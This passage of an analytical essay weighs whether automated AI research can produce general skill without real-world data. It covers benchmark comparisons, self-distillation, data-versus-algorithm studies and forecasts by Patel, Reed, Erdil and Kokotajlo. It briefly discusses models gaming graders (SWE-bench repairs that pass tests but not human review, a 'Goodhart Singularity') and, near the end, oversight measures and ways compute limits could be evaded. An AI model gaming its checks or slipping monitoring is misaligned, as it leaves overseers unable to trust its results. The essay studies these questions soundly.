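All three columns use the same kind of score. GPT-6 Astra scores about three times as high as Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but lower on the first five levels of Witness, which mostly teach the rules. Over all twenty levels, GPT-6 Astra leads by 3 points, slightly more than the variation in Fable 5's scores between repeated runs. If ARC-AGI-3 scores measured a general ability to learn new games, GPT-6 Astra's threefold lead there should have produced a clearer lead on Witness. The comparison is imperfect because the tests present their games differently and allow different kinds of memory, and Witness has no published scores for the newest models. Even so, some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 is probably specific to that test.

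None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra merely recalled its training. The private games were new to it, and it worked out their rules and goals by playing. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record which control turned which part and the order in which to use the controls. As in the XLand results, it learned new tasks quickly within a family that may have been familiar. The top-100-games test would require other abilities, since commercial games are long, many run in real time, and many depend on recognising objects and guessing what a character wants.

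### From short tasks to long ones

Companies can train models most cheaply on tasks that last minutes or hours, and hope that the models will then handle jobs that last months. Patel doubts this because Amodei said that a model may perform worse on contexts longer than those it trained on. Patel asks why practice on office tasks should carry over to building a business if training on short contexts doesn't fully carry over to long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining a technical weakness in how models handle long inputs, which developers can reduce by training on longer ones, and this is a separate issue from whether a model can pursue a goal for a year.

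Some arithmetic shows which skill the bet depends on. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, a model makes a mistake on a share *e* of them, and it notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing is

(1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task and corrects none of its mistakes, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it corrects 99 in 100, it succeeds 95% of the time. So recovery from error could turn a model that is fairly good at short tasks into one that is good at long ones, even if it made just as many mistakes at each step. Recovery is also plausibly a general skill, since checking one's work is useful in every domain.

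How easily a model can check its work varies by domain, however. In mathematics, Lean rejects an invalid step at once, which is probably one reason models have produced proofs thousands of pages long. In business, a bad hire or a mispriced product may not look like a mistake for a year. Schulman listed models' poor ability to check their own work among their remaining limitations. A model that learned to recover from obvious errors, such as those that make a test fail, may not have learned to notice less obvious ones.

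Witness gives a little evidence that doing well early in a game and finishing it are different skills. Each game has 20 levels, and a run ends when the model fails one. Fable 5 had the best score on the first five levels but finished only 2 of 85 runs. The Pro version of GPT-6 Astra scored lower on those levels but finished 10.

### Learning after release

Most models learn nothing lasting from the work they do for users. Patel estimates that labs use 30–50% of their computing to serve models. He considers the resulting experience their most valuable data, because it shows what organisations need and where models go wrong. He compares a current model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. Several proposals aim to let models learn from this work.

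The simplest way to let a model learn from more experience is to make its context longer, but this takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights kept only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, some 35 million times less. An hour of video takes around a million tokens, so an assistant that watched 1,000 hours of office work, about six months, would need a billion tokens and 320 terabytes. Developers can compress a context, and most of what happens in an office is not worth keeping word for word. Patel thinks people learn by extracting a few lessons and forgetting the rest, which is a reason to store the lessons in the weights instead.

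On-policy self-distillation is a method for doing that. "Distillation" means training one model to match another's predictions, and "on-policy" means that the model trains on its own attempts. Here both models have the same weights, but only one has the experience in its context:

1. A model works with a user through a long session and accumulates knowledge of the job in its context. This version is the teacher.
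2. A fresh copy, without that context, attempts a task of the same kind. This is the student.
3. At each token of the student's attempt, the training program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many attempts, the student behaves as though it had the session in its context, and the developer can delete the session.

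A common measure of the disagreement at one token is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of

*S* × log₂(*S* / *T*),

where *S* is the student's probability and *T* is the teacher's. Suppose that, at one firm, the finance director has to approve large invoices. The teacher learned this during the session and, at the point where the approver is named, gives "director" 95% and "manager" 5%. The student guesses "manager" with 90% and "director" with 10%. The disagreement is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.95) = 3.4 bits. Where the student already agrees with the teacher it is zero, so the training changes little except what the session taught.

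Unlike ordinary RL, this method doesn't need a grader, and it gives a signal at every token instead of one score per attempt. It should also disturb the model's other skills less than training the model to reproduce a transcript of the working day. But after the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's predictions there are not much use. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

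However, the method can only pass on what the teacher learned in the session, so it works no better than in-context learning. It is also unclear whose weights should change, because another firm may have a different approver. Products that already learn from use avoid this problem by training the model on one task with data from all users. The coding tool Cursor, for example, predicts a programmer's next edit and learns which suggestions people accept, using data from more than 400 million requests a day.

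The more speculative proposal is rehearsal, which Patel calls dreaming. After a session, the model would build a simulation of the work it had seen and practise in it, so a few hours of real experience could support thousands of hours of practice. The precedent is EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero that learns Atari games. Both programs learn to predict what each move will do and play out many imagined continuations before choosing one. Patel says EfficientZero would probably beat a person if each had spent two hours with an unfamiliar game. Whether that makes it a more efficient learner depends on whether the imagined games count as experience.

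EfficientZero is a good precedent for rehearsal, but it doesn't show that practice produces general ability, since it learns every game from scratch. Atari games also have few rules, and two hours of play reveals most of them. A simulated client would reflect only what the model had already noticed or guessed about real clients. Practising against it could make a negotiator quicker and more consistent, but it could not reveal that a real client was about to be taken over.

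### What success would change

Patel's forecast for the end of 2027 combines these ideas. RL makes a model competent enough for people to give it real work a little outside what it has practised. The model works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the developer distils what the model learned into its weights, which makes it competent at work a little further from its original practice, and the process repeats. Each step needs only near transfer, for which there is good evidence, and enough steps could take the model to a domain too distant to reach in one.

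This would leave much of Reed's argument standing. The model would still become skilled at a task by doing it or something close to it, and the experience would still come from deployment, which is where Reed said companies would have to get it. What would change is the amount. In the earlier formula for effective practice, a general ability to learn multiplies the value of each hour a model spends in a domain:

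*E* = *k* × *h* + *r* × *H*.

Here *h* is the time spent on the task itself, now including experience gained in context, and *H* is the time spent on other tasks. An hour spent on other tasks has a small value, *r*, and *k* is the gain in learning speed from varied training. If *h* is zero, *k* makes no difference. If *k* is 1, a system can't learn a domain that takes 10,000 hours unless that much practice is available. If *k* is 1,000, an invented figure, ten hours are enough, and most jobs can provide that.

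The main limit on learning would then be access to the work. An AI system could learn a firm's accounts in a week because the firm can hand them over. Learning which drone helps most at the front would still require somebody to fly drones there, though a faster learner would need fewer flights. Some results, such as whether a company's strategy was sound, take years to appear, and even a fast learner would have to wait for them unless other people's records of similar decisions were a good enough substitute.

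## Could automated AI research create skill in fields it cannot practise?

An AI system that learned faster would need less experience of each kind of work, but building one would take research. Many people in AI companies expect AI to do much of that research, with each model helping to design a better successor, a process they call recursive self-improvement. Reed disputes the strongest version of this idea, in which the process happens almost entirely inside a few data centres and quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at practically everything.

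Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but doubts that models improving themselves in a data centre could learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company without ever practising either. If skill needs practice and companies lack the data for it, an automated researcher would have to get around the shortage, perhaps by learning more from less data, simulating the task, or picking up the skill after leaving the data centre. Reed argues that none of these would work.

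### Reed's case for deployment

Reed argues that faster learning can't help where there is no data. Reed also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in capability per unit of computing to better data rather than better algorithms.

Another problem with simulated practice is that the automated researchers couldn't tell whether it was working. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that its automatic graders accept, so a model can raise its score without writing more usable code. Reed then imagines Claude 8 trying out a new training method to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Inside the data centre, the only way to judge the method is a written test of becoming president, and whoever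 wrote it may not know what wins elections. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's title refers to AI that keeps improving on its own tests and only appears to be approaching superintelligence.

This is a difficulty even in coding, which has better graders than most fields. But a company can pay maintainers to review a sample of repairs and use their verdicts to correct the grader, without deploying the system across the economy. Reed's argument is much stronger for elections, where nobody can pay to learn the result in advance.

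Reed's more speculative argument, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some data doesn't exist until people act. Millions of people show what they value by what they buy and sell, so information about which product will succeed exists only once the product reaches them. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack that information. Herbie Bradley, whose posts Reed draws on, adds that the work itself may change as firms adopt AI, which would make older records a poor guide to what is left to automate.

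Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed rarely plays it and spends weeks preparing with online strategy threads, but finds that the plan has almost no predictive value after five minutes. Reed expects a superintelligence that has just left its data centre to have a similar experience.

The example shows that a plan made without opponents is unreliable, but it gives little indication of how much play would fix it. A player who learned quickly could recover during the remaining hours and start the next game much stronger. Hayek's point also covers fewer cases than Reed needs. Whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so the obstacle is the cost and duration of experiments. And past purchases leave records that a model could use to predict some future ones.

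Reed considers whether automated researchers could first perfect a learning algorithm and then let it acquire everything else after release. But Reed asks how they would recognise a good learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on, which evolution had. This objection matters most because it applies even if the algorithm would need very little data.

An AI company could also recreate parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this may well happen but would be slow and very expensive. Either way, Reed concludes that AI cannot gain broad superhuman skill until it works in the real economy.

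### Patel's change of mind

Reed names Patel as an ally because Patel had written that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". Their views were still close in June 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, which compares people's learning with models', Patel called data "the real driver of progress". His evidence was that openly available models trailed the best commercial ones by only about four months. A rival can copy data by collecting a model's public answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so catching up should have been harder if the tricks mattered most. He also thought it unclear whether models had become much more sample-efficient.

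Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because models had so quickly become able to solve well-defined problems in mathematics.

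He didn't change his mind about models being narrow. In a follow-up discussion, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. What changed is that he now thinks narrow skill is enough to automate AI research. His argument runs as follows:

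1. Models are extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. A researcher changes a training method, runs it and measures the result.
3. Improvements found this way are useful in many domains.
4. Automated researchers could therefore fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be generally capable in the way people are.

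Mathematicians complain, as Ord does, that models can prove theorems but have shown little ability to ask good questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof may be valuable mainly for the theory it leads to, while an AI company mostly wants a method that works. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew attention, its central mechanism, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Models are good at combining known ideas with great persistence.

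OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar forecast in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks that many advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

Patel cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

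The share due to AI is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles the labour and computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double progress with labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and computing both double, so does progress. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and Tadepalli estimates that counting this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half.

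Even a large speed-up wouldn't settle the dispute with Reed. METR measured progress on well-scoped tasks, the kind at which Reed expects AI to improve quickly in a data centre. Twice the usual progress on tests could be the beginning of either Patel's general system or Reed's Goodhart Singularity, which would look much the same at this stage.

### General methods and general skills

Patel and Reed disagree most directly about Patel's third step. Patel argues that researchers developed the transformer to improve translation, and it then turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. Reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and are now useful in many domains.

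The transformer is a method that works in many domains only because developers train it on data from each, so a transformer trained only to translate can't draw. Reasoning models come closer to what Patel needs, since practice in a few subjects seems to have made the trained models themselves more useful elsewhere. But in the experiments on small models, these gains were largest in subjects that pretraining had already covered.

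Better learning methods clearly let a model learn more from each hour of practice. Patel's argument requires them to improve learning so much that a little practice is enough. But by the formula for effective practice, learning speed makes no difference when there is no practice at all, and the model then has only the skill that carries over from other work.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect to overcome the shortage of data. Automated researchers would generate their own data and practice environments and use them to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The resulting system would learn new fields mostly from synthetic data, and would need a small amount of human data or real deployment to verify that it had learned correctly. Some contact with the real task is necessary even in this scenario, so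 the disagreement is over how much.

A small amount of data may be easy to get. If one firm shared its accounts, that would be enough for a model that learned efficiently, and the AI company could then copy the trained model as often as it liked. People learn this efficiently, so it is physically possible. Nobody knows how far today's methods are from doing so, which is why Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, told Patel that he thinks the future of AI depends on the gap between current training methods and the best learner that could run on a chip.

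### Has progress come from algorithms or from data?

If past progress came mostly from better algorithms, automated researchers could plausibly continue it with the data they have, but if it came mostly from better data, Reed's shortage looks more serious. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a published recipe for building a model, including the network's design and the training algorithm, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using recipes and texts from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

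Better text gave the same performance with 12.0 times less computing, and better recipes with 3.7 times less. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 44, almost halving it every year. About 3.6 of the halvings came from data and 1.9 from recipes. This appears to support Ho, Millidge and Patel's position in June.

The largest of these runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, and commercial models use around ten million times as many. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less at that scale, because a big model, unlike a small one, has room to store mediocre text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, by preventing failures such as numerical instability. A comparison at a fixed, small amount of computing can't measure that benefit.

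Some recipes also become more useful as runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 on a small run and 4 on a large one. If one of the improvements in Patel and Han's recipes behaved like this, the gain from recipes would rise from 3.7 to about 13.5 at large scale, slightly more than the small-scale gain from data.

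Hardly any of the improvement from the 2019 data collection to the 2025 one required anyone to record a new kind of work. The 2019 collection, which supplied most of GPT-2's training data, contained about nine billion tokens. The 2025 one drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel concludes that machine-learning researchers made these gains without being experts in anything else, so an automated researcher could make them too. Greenblatt had suggested the same to him, since a researcher can test a filter by training a model on the filtered text and measuring how well it does.

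I think this is a good answer to anyone who infers from the study that automated research must stall.

It doesn't answer Reed, because filtering can't produce records that nobody made. Patel and Han say there is a limit to how much curating a fixed supply of text can help, and they didn't test whether synthetic data can extend that supply.

### What Kaplan counts as algorithmic

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

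Patel and Han hold computing fixed and separate recipes from data, whereas Kaplan contrasts algorithmic progress with computing power. Under Kaplan's division, better data would normally count as algorithmic progress, because it too gets more capability out of the same number of operations. If Kaplan is using the term this way, the two findings are compatible, and his provides little evidence either way on whether Reed's missing data matters.

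They also cover different stages of training. Patel and Han studied only pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on RL, with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
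|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below both reasoning models. thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

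Most of the progress in that period therefore happened at a stage that Patel and Han's experiment leaves out. RL depends on a general method and on a supply of tasks to practise. Kaplan's figures don't separate the two, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 looks more like the result of a new method. Later gains may owe more to the environments and expert examples that companies were buying by then. In June, Patel saw each skill as needing its own data of this kind.

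Pachocki offers better evidence for the general view. OpenAI has for years tracked its models' loss on text kept out of training, and each large improvement brought abilities that nobody had specifically aimed at. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, GPT-4 could reason in steps, and a recent model began to produce major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the recent model's loss of 0.76 means a probability of 47%.

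However, the text here is OpenAI's own code, and the newest abilities Pachocki lists are in cybersecurity and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. A measure based on code might track ability in those domains much better than ability in negotiation. The recent gains are also hard to interpret. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability haven't accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital.

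### Who defines the measure?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part of the problem. Somebody must define a score before anyone can improve it, and Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming". That conversion happens through good data and environments, so saying that AI will automate data does not answer the objection.

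Patel replied that general measures already exist, such as pretraining loss. Researchers could also measure how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how quickly a model trained only on text written up to 1700 works out general relativity. None of these measures depends on a particular training method, and he expects a real improvement in intelligence to show up on many of them at once.

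This answers part of the objection, because the measures are much harder to game than a marking scheme for business plans, and together they would catch many false improvements. But everything on Patel's list has a definite answer or a winning condition. If researchers select a learning method for how quickly it learns games and theorems, it might still be slow to learn to judge a client's mood. GPT-6 Astra had a threefold lead over Fable 5 on one set of unfamiliar games but almost none on another, so even measures of fast learning can be narrower than they look. Reed makes the same objection in asking how to recognise a good learner without varied real problems.

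Patel could reply that AI companies have plenty of varied problems. Their models already do work for many customers, and their own staff do marketing, legal and financial work. Reed admits that companies benefit from being their own customers in coding, and in some marketing and legal work. The isolated data centre in Reed's argument is an extreme case, and a real company could test a new learner on far more than games.

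### How much the forecasts depend on this

In late November, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

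Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how far they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that limitations such as data inefficiency will then disappear fairly quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that both men gave a 75% chance that AI will fully automate AI research before 2029. Kokotajlo would then need to think that rapid, general progress follows in at least two cases out of three, while Erdil would think so in about one case out of four. Data accounts for only part of that gap, since Erdil also doubts that research can accelerate for long without more computing. Their positions don't follow from their views on practice either. Erdil co-wrote the Mechanize essay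 that predicts broad generalisation from varied practice, yet he is the more cautious of the two. He also expects AI to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027 and to fold laundry at about human speed, so a long wait for full automation doesn't mean slow progress in each field.

### What each view implies

If Reed is right, organisations that hold detailed records of real work have more power than they realise. Reed thinks they should use it, as Ukraine is doing with its military data, and sees an opportunity for Europe. Europe is unlikely to build the leading models but has long experience of science and industry. AI companies might also take over one industry at a time, since running the business would give them the data.

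If Patel is right, such records will be less valuable in the long run, because a fast learner needs few of them and could get them from whichever firm agreed first. A hospital or manufacturer that held out for a better price could lose the sale because a competitor's records were enough. Records of rare events would probably keep their value longest, since a buyer can't get them just by finding another willing firm.

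The views also differ on where oversight should focus. Reed thinks the growing attention to AI research inside companies may be misplaced, because the next stage of progress will come from deployment, which outsiders can see. If Patel or Pachocki is right, the most important changes could happen before any product reaches the public. Amodei's proposals for US law would cover that earlier stage. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and to give independent assessors the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

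What to measure depends on the same dispute. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and could push developers towards more RL. He would rather combine tests of finished models with outside auditors, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor, ITHome reports. Limits on computing have a similar weakness. The figure of 10^26 operations includes RL, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, so smaller and unmonitored computing clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

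Reed's view is less reassuring about research inside companies than it seems. A model can practise breaking into computers entirely within a data centre, because the attack either works or fails. Even if automated research produced only a narrow system, its skill could be in a dangerous domain, and regulators who watched only deployment would learn about it late.

On both Reed's and Patel's views, software, mathematics and AI research change first. Reed would then expect progress wherever customers share their data, and much later in fields such as politics and drug development. Patel expects the order to matter less, because he thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. On his view, drug trials would still take time, because a disease progresses at its own pace however quickly researchers learn.
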